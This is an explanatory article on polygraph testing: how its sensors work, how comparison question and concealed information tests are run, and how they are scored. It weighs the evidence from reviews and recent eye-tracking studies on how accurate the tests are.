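# What the failure of polygraph testing teaches about reading minds from bodies

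## What does a polygraph record, and how is a test run?

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure, pulse and skin conductance (how easily a weak electric current crosses the skin) while the person answers questions. Police forces and government agencies use it to judge whether someone is lying, mainly in the United States but also in Israel, Japan and Canada. The machine registers only bodily reactions, so its popular name, "lie detector", overstates what it does. An examiner or a computer program infers from those reactions that an answer was false. Leonarde Keeler, whose machine became the model for most later ones, believed firmly in the method but conceded that "there is no such thing as a 'lie detector,'" according to Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector*.

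In 1915 William Moulton Marston, a graduate student in psychology at Harvard, began measuring people's blood pressure while he questioned them. He soon thought the method practically infallible at detecting lies. He used it in jail on James Frye, who had confessed to murdering a Washington doctor and then withdrawn the confession. Marston believed Frye's denial, but the trial judge would not let the jury hear about the test. An appeals court upheld the judge in 1923, ruling that a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" and that the blood pressure test had not. The *Frye* rule dominated American law on scientific testimony for the next 70 years, and most courts kept polygraph results out. The technique spread quickly outside the courts. John Larson, a police psychologist in Berkeley, built a machine in 1921 that recorded pulse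 and breathing continuously, and Keeler made it portable and added the skin channel. Police departments across the country bought polygraphs in the 1930s and 1940s. In 1946 Keeler tested all 690 employees of a contractor at the Oak Ridge nuclear site. By the 1970s examiners were testing more employees and job applicants than criminal suspects. A 1988 federal law stopped most private employers from requiring the test but exempted government agencies.

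### What the sensors pick up

An inflated cuff around the upper arm, like the one a doctor uses, records both the pulse and slower changes in blood pressure. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, describes what drives these readings. The autonomic nervous system controls the body's involuntary functions. Its sympathetic branch raises heart rate and blood pressure, and its parasympathetic branch lowers them. Pressure receptors in the neck arteries trigger a reflex that dampens changes in blood pressure. But blood pressure also rises in anticipation, for instance just before a person stands up or when they expect a threat. An accusing question could plausibly have the same effect. Under stress, some people mainly show increased sympathetic activity, some mainly show reduced parasympathetic activity, and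 others show both, so two equally frightened people may produce different readings.

For the skin channel, two electrodes on the fingers pass a small current through the hand. The palms are dense with sweat glands, and when sympathetic nerves activate a gland, it fills with fluid and current crosses that patch of skin more easily. Laboratory studies of deception have found this the most sensitive of the channels. The apparent size of a reaction depends on whether it is measured as conductance or resistance (one divided by conductance). Each active gland opens another path for the current, so the glands' conductances add up, but their resistances do not. Suppose a question makes an examinee's glands add 1 microsiemens of conductance. If the skin started at 5 microsiemens, its resistance drops from 200 to about 167 kilohms; if it started at 10, its resistance drops only from 100 to about 91.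 The same reaction looks more than three times as large on a resistance readout when the hand is drier. An examiner who reads resistance can therefore rank two questions wrongly just because the examinee's palms grew damper between them.

Bands around the chest and abdomen stretch with each breath, recording the rate and relative depth of breathing. Neurons in the brainstem control breathing automatically, adjusting it to the carbon dioxide and oxygen in the blood, but people can override them at will. Breathing also affects the other channels. A sharp sniff reliably produces a skin response, so examiners use the breathing record partly to check whether a jump in another channel came from the question or from a breath.

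To infer a lie from these traces, an examiner has to assume that lying arouses the person, that the arousal changes the body, that the sensors detect the change, and that nothing else in the room would have produced it.

### A test about a missing $800

The most common polygraph test is the comparison question test (CQT), also called the control question test. Suppose $800 disappears from a locked cash box in an office, and a bookkeeper who had a key agrees to take the test.

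The session begins with an interview, which may last from half an hour to two hours or longer, according to the National Research Council. The examiner asks about the bookkeeper's health, discusses the theft, and watches how the bookkeeper behaves. The examiner also goes over the test questions in advance. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) explains that this preview ensures the examinee understands each question and isn't surprised by any of them, since surprise alone would show up on the chart.

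Many examiners add a demonstration. The bookkeeper picks a number between three and seven and then, while connected to the polygraph, answers "no" to every question of the form "Was it 4?" The examiner points out the reaction that revealed the number. In some versions the bookkeeper draws the number from a stacked deck of cards, so the examiner already knows it. The demonstration is meant to persuade the bookkeeper that the polygraph catches lies. That belief gives a guilty person more reason to fear the questions that follow and an innocent person less.

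Then come the questions themselves, to which the bookkeeper answers only yes or no:

| Kind of question | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | "Is today Thursday?" | To let the bookkeeper settle and absorb the jolt that any opening question gives |
| Relevant | "Did you take the $800 from the cash box?" | To accuse |
| Comparison | "Before this job, did you ever take anything that wasn't yours?" | To make even an honest person uneasy |

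Nearly everyone has taken something that wasn't theirs. But the examiner has conducted the interview so that admitting it would look bad, and expects an innocent bookkeeper to say "no" and feel uncomfortable about it. Examiners call this answer a probable lie. In a later variant, the directed-lie test, the examiner tells the bookkeeper to give a false "no" to the comparison questions. This takes less skill and leaves less room for misunderstanding.

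The verdict depends on which kind of question the bookkeeper reacts to more strongly. In theory, an innocent bookkeeper is less worried about the theft and reacts more to the question about past dishonesty, while a guilty one is more worried about the theft and reacts more to the question about the cash box. Examiners compare reactions within one person because bodies differ too much for any fixed size of reaction to indicate a lie. The theory makes the strong assumption that an innocent suspect will be more troubled by a vague question about the past than by an accusation that could lead to dismissal or prosecution.

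The examiner goes through the list several times and gets a chart from each run. The scorer then compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a comparison question, channel by channel, and gives each channel a number from −3 to +3. A negative number means the relevant question drew the stronger reaction, a positive number means the comparison question did, and zero means there was no difference. If the cash-box question brings a clearly larger skin response, a slightly larger rise in blood pressure and no difference in breathing, the channels score −2, −1 and 0, and the pair scores −3. Three relevant questions on three charts give nine such pairs, and the scorer adds up their scores. If the cut-offs are −6 and +6, a total of −11 classifies the bookkeeper as deceptive, +9 classifies the bookkeeper as truthful, and +2 is inconclusive.

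Those cut-offs are policy choices, and physiology does not determine them. The National Research Council makes this point and found little awareness of it among the agencies it spoke to. The same bookkeeper could produce the same charts and get a different verdict under stricter or looser rules.

When a chart suggests deception, the examiner usually remarks that the bookkeeper seems to have a problem with the question about the cash box and asks why. The bookkeeper may confess, or may have misunderstood the question, in which case the examiner explains it and runs another chart. Throughout, the examiner is forming an opinion of the bookkeeper's honesty, and that opinion can affect both the questioning and the reading of the charts. Because the result depends on the interrogation as well as the recording, the National Research Council calls it misleading to describe the examination as a purely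 physiological measurement.

### Incidents, employees and applicants

The bookkeeper took a specific-incident test, which concerns one known event, so the examiner could ask precise questions, such as whether the bookkeeper took the money that left the box on Tuesday. If investigators have also held back details that only the thief would know, they can use another format, the concealed information test (CIT), which checks whether a person reacts more strongly to a true detail than to plausible false ones.

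Agencies also use polygraph tests to screen current employees when nothing is known to have happened. With no specific event to ask about, the examiner has to ask questions that cover every event that might matter, such as "Have you released classified information to any unauthorized person?" The National Research Council imagines an employee who once carried a classified report out of a secured area for a minute without wrapping it properly. That employee may remember the lapse and react to the question, while a colleague with the same lapse may think it too trivial to count and feel nothing. Both answer "no", and it's hard to say whether either has lied or whether the test judged them correctly. Vague questions are also a problem for the comparison question test, which depends on the contrast between questions about the matter being investigated and general questions about past dishonesty.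 A general question about leaking secrets resembles a general question about past dishonesty much more than "Did you take the $800?" does.

Screening job applicants also requires a guess about their future behavior. An intelligence agency wants to know whether a recruit will betray secrets they have not yet been given, but the examiner can ask only about the past, and often about a different kind of conduct, such as drug use. Even if the examiner could tell perfectly whether an applicant lied about drugs, the agency still wouldn't know whether people who lie about drugs go on to spy. The National Research Council searched the polygraph literature for a plausible theory linking such lies to later spying, and for evidence of a link, and found neither.

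### How to tell whether a test works

To check any of these tests, researchers need independent knowledge of who lied, which is called ground truth. In a laboratory they have it because they told some of the volunteers to lie. In a criminal case they may have to rely on a confession or a conviction, and either can be wrong.

Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of the Polygraph* works through an imaginary group of 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty. Scaled down to 100 people, and with inconclusive results left out, the example looks like this:

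| Verdict | Lying | Truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Truthful | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that 50 liars and 50 truthful people take a polygraph test. The test classes 40 of the liars as deceptive, so its sensitivity, the share of liars it catches, is 80%. It also classes 8 of the truthful people as deceptive, a false positive rate of 16%. The base rate, the share of liars among everyone tested, is 50% whatever test is used. Of the 48 people who fail, 8 are truthful, or one in six. That share would change with the base rate even if the test's sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same.

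Sensitivity and the false positive rate also rise and fall together as the cut-off moves. The National Research Council gives the example of a test that flags 50% of liars and 12% of truthful people as deceptive under a lenient cut-off, but 88% of liars and half of truthful people under a stricter one. Because no single pair of percentages describes such a test fairly, researchers plot sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the accuracy index (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test in the example has an index of 0.8, and the one used for the table has an index of 0.9.

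Validity is broader. It is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Good results with one set of volunteers are only partial evidence of validity. The Council draws an analogy with airport X-ray machines. Security staff can trust these machines with bags unlike any in the trials because engineers understand how different materials appear in the image. An agency would need a similar explanation of why lying produces the reactions on the chart to trust a lie test with a new kind of person.

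Polygraph accuracy is usually compared with how well people detect lies without an instrument, which is not very well. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or aids. On average they were right 54% of the time. Usually half of the statements were lies, so tossing a coin would have scored 50%. The judges recognised 47% of the lies, which is their sensitivity, and 61% of the truths, which gives a false positive rate of 39%. Assuming the usual bell-shaped scores, these rates correspond to an accuracy index of very roughly 0.56.

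The judges tended to believe what they heard, so the 54% depends on the even mix of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines this issue in a reanalysis of the same data. If only one statement in ten had been a lie and the judges had judged the same way, they would have scored about 60% without being any better at spotting lies. They were also judging strangers after a brief encounter, whereas a polygraph examiner may have talked with the suspect for two hours and read the case file. If an examiner beats 54%, the improvement may come mostly from the interview and the file rather than the sensors.

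## Does lying leave its own mark on the body?

Psychologists have found no bodily reaction that occurs only when people lie. John Shepard raised this objection as early as 1917 in a letter about Marston's work, writing that such changes are "an index of activity, of 'something doing,'" and could have many causes. Some defenders of the polygraph now accept the point. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate from a British centre for security research, the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin argues for the test but agrees that it does not measure a "lie response". The dispute is over whether an examiner can arrange the questions so that a strong reaction still points to a lie.

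### From a lie to a line on the chart

Suppose the bookkeeper denies taking the $800 and their palms begin to sweat. The sweat is evidence of a lie only if lying causes a distinct mental state, that state reliably causes sweating, and nothing else about the question makes them sweat. The National Research Council examined these assumptions and found several of them weak.

Researchers disagree about what the mental state is. Marston thought it was fear. Others have proposed a conflict between the habit of honesty and the wish to hide the truth, an emotion triggered by remembering the crime, or the threat of punishment. The National Research Council found no study that tested these theories against one another. Under each theory, innocent people could also react. Someone who once suffered from a false accusation may dread another, a victim may react to any mention of the crime, and an innocent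 suspect who expects not to be believed faces the same punishment as a guilty one.

A 1967 card experiment by Kugelmass, Lieblich and Bergman makes it hard to attribute the body's reaction to the lie itself. People picked a card from a set and were then asked about each card whether it was the one they had picked. When they answered no every time, they lied only about the card they had picked, and their bodies reacted differently to that card than to the rest. The same thing happened when they answered yes every time, even though their answer about the real card was then their only true one. They seem to have reacted to the card because it meant something to them, whether or not they lied about it.

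Mental states and bodily responses are also only loosely linked. Experiments have found that different bodily measures of arousal correlate only weakly, even within one person, and in some tasks heart rate falls as skin conductance rises. These results contradict Walter Cannon's 1929 proposal that a threat sets off the sympathetic nervous system as a whole, in the "fight-or-flight" reaction. If he were right, sweat, blood pressure and breathing would all track a single quantity, arousal, and an examiner could sensibly add up their scores. Given the weak correlations, a total of −11 on the bookkeeper's charts may combine readings of different things.

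The hardest assumption to defend is that only lying causes the reaction. A loyal weapons scientist may well react more to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft. Truthful people can fear being disbelieved, and on a chart that fear can look like a liar's fear of being caught. The National Research Council also pointed to evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already presume them guilty.

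The evidence on stigma comes from experiments that resemble a polygraph session. Researchers attached blood pressure cuffs and other sensors to volunteers and gave them tasks, often cooperative ones. Both members of devalued groups and people who interacted with them showed signs of threat. Their hearts pumped less blood, their blood vessels resisted the flow more, and their blood pressure rose. These signs typically appeared during the tasks but not at rest. African Americans and members of other racially stigmatised groups also showed larger rises in blood pressure while answering difficult test items. Nobody had asked these volunteers to lie or told them that the equipment could detect lying. The studies show that a person can have this reaction without deceiving anyone, but not how often it makes an honest person fail a real polygraph test. It would do so only if the person felt more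 threatened by the accusing questions than by the comparison questions.

An examiner's suspicions could produce that difference. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal showed in the 1960s that experimenters' expectations can unintentionally shift their results. An examiner who has read the file and thinks the bookkeeper did it may become colder or more insistent when asking about the cash box, and the bookkeeper may react to that change. In the debate at CREST, the psychologist Aldert Vrij says research has shown that examiners who believe a suspect is guilty emphasize the accusing questions more, which makes the suspect more likely to fail. Grubin answers that this is bad practice, which supervision can catch. He may be right about a well-run programme, but the verdict would then depend on the quality of supervision as well as the examinee's physical responses.

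### Reasoning backwards from a reaction

In a typical experiment, researchers tell some people to lie and then measure how many of them react. This gives the probability of a reaction given a lie. An examiner has seen the reaction and needs the probability of a lie. Bayes' rule connects the two, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

P(lie | reaction) = P(reaction | lie) × P(lie) ÷ P(reaction)

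The last term counts reactions from everyone, including truthful people. Suppose ten people had keys to the cash box, one of them is the thief, and the police have no other clue. Suppose also that 80% of liars and 16% of truthful people fail the test. The probability that any one key holder fails is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.9, or 0.224. If the bookkeeper, who is one of the ten, fails, the probability that he is the thief is 0.08 ÷ 0.224, or about 36%.

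Now suppose that the accusation frightens honest people more than the test's designers expected, and 40% of them fail. Thieves react as before, but the probability that a bookkeeper who fails is the thief drops to 18%. An experiment that tested only liars could not reveal this drop. Lawyers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for confusing the probability that a guilty person fails with the probability that a person who fails is guilty. DNA matching avoids the problem almost entirely because innocent people so rarely match. The National Research Council found very little research on how conditions other than deception might lead a polygraph examiner to judge a chart deceptive.

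### Do the comparison questions solve the problem?

The comparison question test is meant to cancel out general nervousness by subtracting one reaction from another. A bookkeeper who is nervous about the whole session should react to the question about past dishonesty as well as to the one about the cash box.

According to Grubin, an innocent person would react more to the comparison question because the body responds to salience, meaning how much a question matters to the person and how much mental work it provokes. An honest bookkeeper asked about past dishonesty searches through real memories, but has none to search when accused of a theft they had no part in. On this view, the comparison question does not need to draw a lie. Grubin mentions a study in which the comparison question was whether there was something odd about the colour blue, and the examinee only had to think the question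 was important.

But subtraction isolates the effect of lying only if the two questions are otherwise alike, and an innocent person may fear the accusing question more because more depends on the answer. Ben-Shakhar's (2012) main objection, in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, is that "Did you do it?" highly arouses both honest and deceptive suspects in a real investigation. Appealing to salience instead of fear does not solve the problem, since few things are more salient to an innocent person than an accusation of a serious crime. The National Research Council noted that mock-crime studies had offered no independent evidence that truthful people find the comparison questions at least as arousing as the accusing ones.

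It also found that examiners' habits conflict with any theory based on significance or novelty. Examiners go over the questions beforehand, which should weaken the reaction to them, and they word the comparison questions to provoke, although such a theory would call for bland ones. Vrij reports that Charles Honts, a leading researcher who supports the test, concedes that no one knows why it works but considers its results good enough. There is precedent for this position, since some psychological tests are trusted purely because they have a long record of correct results with the kind of people who take them. Researchers have long disputed whether the comparison question test has such a record of accuracy for criminal suspects. It has no such record for spies, because researchers cannot assemble a large group of active spies to test.

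The hunt for the Green River Killer in the United States produced both kinds of polygraph error. *Fast & furious* (Mizrahi and klein Selle, 2024) recounts that the taxi driver Melvin Foster failed a comparison question test although he was innocent, while Gary Ridgway passed one in 1984. DNA evidence implicated Ridgway in 2001, and he was eventually convicted of 49 murders. Two results cannot establish an error rate. The case also suggests a different way to question a suspect. The killer had knotted a pair of blue jeans around the first victim's neck, so an examiner could have asked which article of clothing the killer used and offered a black sweater, a purple shirt, blue jeans, a red scarf and a green jacket as possible answers.

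### Looking for a memory instead of a lie

The psychologist David Lykken introduced the concealed information test in 1959. Suppose the thief in the bookkeeper's office hid the empty cash box in a laundry bag, and only the thief and the investigators know this. The examiner names six hiding places, including the laundry bag, and records the reaction to each. An innocent bookkeeper may be frightened, angry or ill at ease with the examiner, but cannot tell which answer is correct, so these feelings should not produce a stronger reaction to any one of the six. The reactions to the false answers therefore provide the baseline that the comparison questions were supposed to provide.

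They also allow the examiner to work out the risk to an innocent person in advance. If the six answers are equally plausible, the correct one will draw the largest reaction by luck one time in six. The probability of this happening on two separate questions is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or just under 3%, and on three questions it is 1/216. An examiner who requires the largest reaction to the correct answer on every question will miss thieves who react weakly to one of them, so examiners usually settle for a high total score and accept more risk. *What's on your mind* (2014) describes a tradeoff in which investigators can use the test in fewer situations than a lie detector, but can set the risk of a false accusation very low beforehand when they do use it.

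The theory behind the test begins with Ivan Pavlov, who saw that his dogs' trained responses failed when something unexpected happened, because the dogs turned to investigate. Psychologists call this reaction the orienting response. People show it to new things and to things that matter to them, such as their own name overheard at a noisy party. Skin conductance rises, the pupils widen, breathing becomes shallower and the heart slows. Ben-Shakhar reports that people who recognise a crime detail show the same pattern. As the theory predicts, their reactions fade with repetition and grow when the critical item comes up less often. People who remember the details better are also easier to detect.

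The orienting response doesn't fully explain these reactions. The heart can stay slow for 15 seconds after a critical item, while an orienting response usually lasts no more than five. *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition* describes a newer proposal that people also react because they are trying to suppress their arousal. People can also react to an item because it reminds them of something else that matters to them. The National Research Council gives the example of a murder committed with a nickel-plated revolver and a suspect who secretly owns a different, unregistered pistol. The suspect might react to every question about handguns while knowing nothing about the murder.

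### How well does it work?

Ben-Shakhar and Elaad's *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test* pooled 80 laboratory studies of the skin response and reported an average effect size of 1.55, and 2.09 for mock crimes. An effect size of 1 means the average scores of two groups differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 1.55 corresponds to an accuracy index of about 0.86, and 2.09 to about 0.93. In a later analysis that Ben-Shakhar describes, effects were stronger when participants had a reason to avoid detection (1.89 against 1.45) and when the examiner asked at least six questions (1.99 against 1.45).

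Some people barely sweat in response to anything. *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, from January 2026, dropped nine of 28 participants from its skin analysis because they showed no response in at least one condition. The remaining 19 had stronger skin responses when they were hiding knowledge, but their breathing showed no such difference.

Other researchers look for recognition in brain waves, using electrodes on the scalp to measure the P300, a positive swing in voltage that begins about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something meaningful. An examiner can present items much faster this way because there is no need to wait for sweat to subside. In 2012 Ben-Shakhar reported an average effect of 2.55 for the P300 and 1.73 for the skin response, but warned that one laboratory had produced 80% of the P300 studies. In the final version of that analysis, published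 two years later, the averages fell to 1.89 and 1.55. The P300 did better only when people were hiding personal facts, and had no advantage in mock crimes, which are closer to police work.

Most of these studies use details that participants have just learned or have known all their lives. Meixner and Rosenfeld (2014), in *Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories*, instead used things their participants had come across in daily life. Their test correctly classified all 24 participants, 12 of whom saw items from their own activities and 12 of whom saw only irrelevant items. With only 12 people in each group, though, a test that wrongly flagged one innocent person in five would still clear all 12 about 7% of the time.

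There is much less evidence from real crimes. Ben-Shakhar knew of only two field studies, both of Israeli police cases. The false positive rates were as low as in the laboratory, at 2% and 5%, but the tests missed 42% of the guilty suspects in one study and 20% in the other. Examiners had asked each suspect only two or so questions, and had given the test straight after a comparison question test, when reactions may already have faded. Asking more questions and giving the test first might have caught more guilty suspects. These results still fit the theory. Innocent people are reliably protected because they don't know the details of the crime, but the test can detect guilty people only if they noticed a detail, remembered it and reacted to it.

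Police in Japan routinely use the concealed information test and do not use the comparison question test. According to Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka (2019), in *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*, about 100 examiners there handle some 5,000 cases a year. An examiner first asks what the suspect already knows about the crime and drops any question the suspect can answer. The examiner then shows the suspect the remaining questions and all their items, and often replaces an item that worries the suspect for a reason unrelated to the crime. If a thief stole a ring, for example, "watch" is a poor false answer for a suspect who has just bought a watch. A typical session has four to seven questions, and the examiner goes through each three to five times, leaving 20 to 30 seconds between items.

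Japanese examiners usually interpret the responses to each question separately, without combining them into a verdict of guilty or innocent. For example, a suspect who recognises the time and place of a burglary, but not where the stolen object lay, may only have driven the car. Matsuda and colleagues cite a blind trial in which 36 examiners read the charts of 152 people, 80 of whom had carried out a mock crime. The examiners called a fifth of the cases inconclusive. In the rest, they identified 86.4% of those who knew about the crime and cleared 94.5% of those who didn't. Nobody has comparable figures for the 5,000 real cases, because the police seldom learn for certain what each suspect knew. Courts discuss only a few of the results each year.

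### Eye tracking against the polygraph in Krakow

The concealed information test does not depend on the polygraph's sensors. In June 2026, *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) compared those sensors with an eye-tracking camera. The Polish team recruited 39 people aged 19 to 60, mainly students and staff of a university in Krakow, and randomly assigned 20 of them to commit a mock theft. These 20 put on a black cap and latex gloves, took a key from a lecturer's jacket, let themselves into the office, opened the lecturer's Gmail account, copied out exam questions and left the copy in a black bag. The other 19 waited for 15 minutes and learned nothing about the theft. Everyone then took both the polygraph and eye-tracking tests, in random order, and the thieves tried to hide what they knew.

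The polygraph test had four questions. A second examiner, who had not been in the room and did not know who was guilty, scored only the skin response. Each question earned two points if the true item drew the largest reaction among five items, or one point if it drew the second largest. A total of at least five points out of eight counted as recognition. The eye-tracking test had seven questions. After each one, the screen showed four pictures together, one of them from the theft, for 7.5 seconds. Participants went through the set three times. A computer program then checked for differences in pupil size and in how long and how often people looked at the true item.

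| | Eye tracking | Polygraph |
|---|---|---|
| Participants scored | 39 | 34 |
| Thieves identified | 18 of 20 | 15 of 17 |
| Innocent people cleared | 19 of 19 | 15 of 17 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 88.2% |

The polygraph column omits five people, three guilty and two innocent. Celniak and colleagues give differing reasons for leaving them out: the expert could not reach a conclusion, some participants had breathed deeply or moved their fingers to disturb the recording, and the data were poor. If all five counted as failures, the polygraph's accuracy would be 30 of 39, or 77%. Police would also want to know how often a test gives no answer, and the camera clearly did better on that measure.

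The polygraph examiner wrongly flagged two of 17 innocent people, about as many as chance would produce. If an innocent person's reactions are random, a test with four questions, five items per question and a pass mark of five points will flag about 10% of innocent people. More questions would have allowed a safer cut-off. The eye-tracking test had more questions, repeated its displays, and showed the items together, while the polygraph test showed them one at a time. The study therefore compares two whole procedures and cannot show that eyes reveal more than sweat does.

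The researchers tested the program on people it had not learned from by repeatedly setting aside two participants, training it on the others and then having it classify those two. This prevents a program from succeeding merely because it was trained on the same person's habits of gaze. But the researchers also tried many combinations of settings to find the one that scored best, and they don't describe testing the finished program on another group. The best of many scores on the same 39 people is likely to be partly luck. The best-scoring method was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of data points. Two other standard methods reached only 64% and 74% on the same recordings.

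Even without that problem, 39 people are too few to establish much. With 37 correct out of 39, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. For the polygraph's 30 out of 34, the range is about 73% to 95%. These ranges overlap widely, and Celniak and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the methods. A program that wrongly flagged one innocent person in ten would still clear all 19 innocent participants about one time in seven.

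Three months later, a team in Belgrade published a similar test with a very different result. In *Looking to Deceive*, Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues (2026) tested 75 psychology students, 25 of whom had stolen an envelope from a professor's office and were trying to hide it. Their programs told these thieves from uninformed innocent students with only 48% to 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Unlike the Krakow team, they did not use pupil size or repeat each display, and they let participants look where they liked. The thieves may have controlled their gaze or just paid less attention. The Krakow figure does not carry over even to this closely related test, so there is less reason still to expect it to hold in a police station.

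### What an examiner has to know first

The third group in the Belgrade experiment was 25 innocent students who had read the details of the theft in a newspaper article and had not been told to hide anything. They looked sooner and longer at the stolen envelope and the other true items. Programs trained to distinguish them from uninformed students correctly identified 76% to 88% of them. The thieves' eye movements were much like those of people who knew nothing. In a real case, the informed students would be innocent people whose eye movements showed that they knew about the crime.

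Press reports, rumours and earlier interrogations can all leak details in this way, and innocent people who learn them can no longer rely on the one-in-six odds. Researchers have tried asking about actions instead of facts ("Did you kill him with a knife?"), so that only the culprit lies. In one study that Ben-Shakhar reviews, this lowered the false positive rate among informed innocent people, but only to 50%, and another study found no benefit. Waiting helps somewhat, because people who only heard about a crime forget its details faster than those who committed it. The Japanese practice of dropping every detail a suspect claims to know protects innocent people better, but a culprit can also use it by saying the detail was in the news.

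The opposite error can occur when a guilty person never noticed the details of the crime or has forgotten them. Both eye-tracking teams used objects that their thieves had handled minutes earlier. A real burglar may take the test weeks later, and if he was drunk or in a hurry, he may never have noticed the colour of the bag. Other suspects have an innocent reason to know the details. If a man says that he came home and found his wife dead, he would know what the room looked like whether or not he killed her. Vrij points out that the test is useless in this case, because the man has no knowledge to conceal.

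It also needs a true answer to place among the false ones, which normally means a known event. Examiners can partly get around this with what Japanese police call a searching test, in which the examiners do not know the right answer themselves. If a woman is missing, they may name several cities and see whether a suspect reacts to one of them. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, tested a similar method. They told some of their 81 participants where a fictional terrorist attack would take place, then moved a dot across a map. Only the informed participants sweated more and breathed less as the dot passed the target. Police can use such a result to decide where to look, but the examiner cannot combine several questions to reduce the risk of a chance reaction without knowing which items are correct. The police must also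 already suspect that there is a missing person or a planned attack to ask about. A security agency that wants to know whether any of its employees is a spy has no such starting point, so it has to go back to asking them directly.

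## How accurate is the polygraph, and why do experts disagree?

Estimates of the comparison question test's accuracy range from little better than guessing to nearly 100%. The averages in the four main reviews fall between roughly 80% and 90% for tests about a specific incident, excluding inconclusive results. Experts disagree mainly about whether the studies behind those averages can be trusted.

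### Four reviews and their numbers

In 1983 the US government planned to give polygraph tests to many more of its employees, and a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served Congress, to examine the evidence. The office found 10 field studies (studies of real cases) and 14 laboratory studies of the comparison question test that met minimum scientific standards. Their results varied so much that the office declined to give a single figure for accuracy. The test cleared 12.5% of the innocent people in one field study and 94.1% in another.

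Twenty years later, the National Research Council reviewed 194 studies and found only 57 that were sound enough to rely on and reported usable data. Those 57 covered 3,681 examinations, mostly in laboratories, and some of the studies evaluated the concealed information test instead.

The next review came from the American Polygraph Association, the largest body of examiners, which had decided that from 2012 its members must use methods supported by published evidence. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) identified the methods that qualified. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) later pooled 138 datasets containing 11,053 decisions. More than 40% of those datasets had appeared too late for the National Research Council to use.

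| Year | Evidence | Main result | Inconclusive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 10 field and 14 laboratory studies | Field: 86% of guilty and 76% of innocent people correctly classed. Laboratory: 64% and 58% | Counted as wrong |
| 2003 | 7 field and 52 laboratory datasets | Median accuracy index of 0.89 in the field and 0.86 in the laboratory | Treated as a middle score |
| 2011 | 38 studies, field and laboratory | 89% correct on single events, 85% on several issues at once, as in screening | Left out |
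| 2021 | 50 field and 88 laboratory datasets | Correlation of 0.69 (field 0.76, laboratory 0.64) | Penalised less than errors |

Much of the apparent difference comes from how inconclusive tests are treated, shown in the last column. In the laboratory studies that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed, 63.7% of guilty people failed the test, 10.4% passed, and about a quarter got no verdict. Leaving out that quarter raises the share of correct verdicts from 64% to about 86%. The polygraph association's 89% also leaves out inconclusive tests, which were 11% of the total. If they are included, about 79% of tests ended with a correct verdict.

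The 2003 figures are easy to misread because an accuracy index is not the percentage of correct verdicts. If liars' and truth-tellers' scores follow bell curves of equal width, half the examinees are lying and everyone gets a verdict, an index of 0.86 means about 78% of verdicts are correct. The middle half of the National Research Council's datasets had indexes from 0.81 to 0.91, which correspond to between 73% and 83% correct. The Council warned against reading the index as a percentage, but Grubin does roughly that in the debate at CREST when he says the Council reported accuracy of 80% to 90%.

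Honts and colleagues measured accuracy by correlating polygraph results with whether people were actually guilty. They coded innocent people as 1 and guilty people as −1, and coded "truthful" verdicts as 1, inconclusive results as 0 and "deceptive" verdicts as −1. A perfect test scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. If a test of 50 guilty and 50 innocent people gets ten in each group wrong and the rest right, the correlation is 0.60. If those ten in each group get inconclusive results instead, it is 0.89.

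A correlation of 0.69 is therefore much better than it sounds. If there were no inconclusive results and errors were divided evenly between liars and truthful people, it would mean that about 85% of verdicts were correct. In 11 typical studies that Honts and colleagues examined more closely, 86% of verdicts were correct, leaving out inconclusive results. But the correlation measures how well the results separate liars from truthful people, not how many people get a correct verdict. A test that failed every liar and gave every truthful person an inconclusive result would score a perfect 1 without clearing anyone. Real tests are far less extreme, but in the 11 typical studies truthful people got inconclusive results almost twice as often as liars, at 18.3% against 10%.

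An average is also a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular test. Among the studies in the 2003 review with a false positive rate of about 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%. Honts and colleagues estimate that 93% of the variation between their datasets reflects real differences rather than chance, and most of it remains unexplained.

In 2003, the National Research Council concluded that specific-incident tests can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who have not learned how to beat them. It also thought the published accuracy figures were almost certainly too high for real investigations. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research published since then and found that these conclusions still held. They accept that the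 test beats chance, but say nobody knows its error rate and that its supporters have misrepresented the 2003 report as supporting claims of 90% accuracy.

Honts and Ben-Shakhar lead the opposing camps, and relations between them are poor. Vrij recalls in the CREST debate that he arranged dinner with both of them at a conference in Maastricht in 2006. Ben-Shakhar came down to the lobby, saw Honts, and left.

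### How a coin toss can look like a perfect test

Field studies usually rely on confessions to establish who lied. Iacono (2001) argues in *Forensic "Lie Detection"* that this makes the polygraph seem far more accurate than it is.

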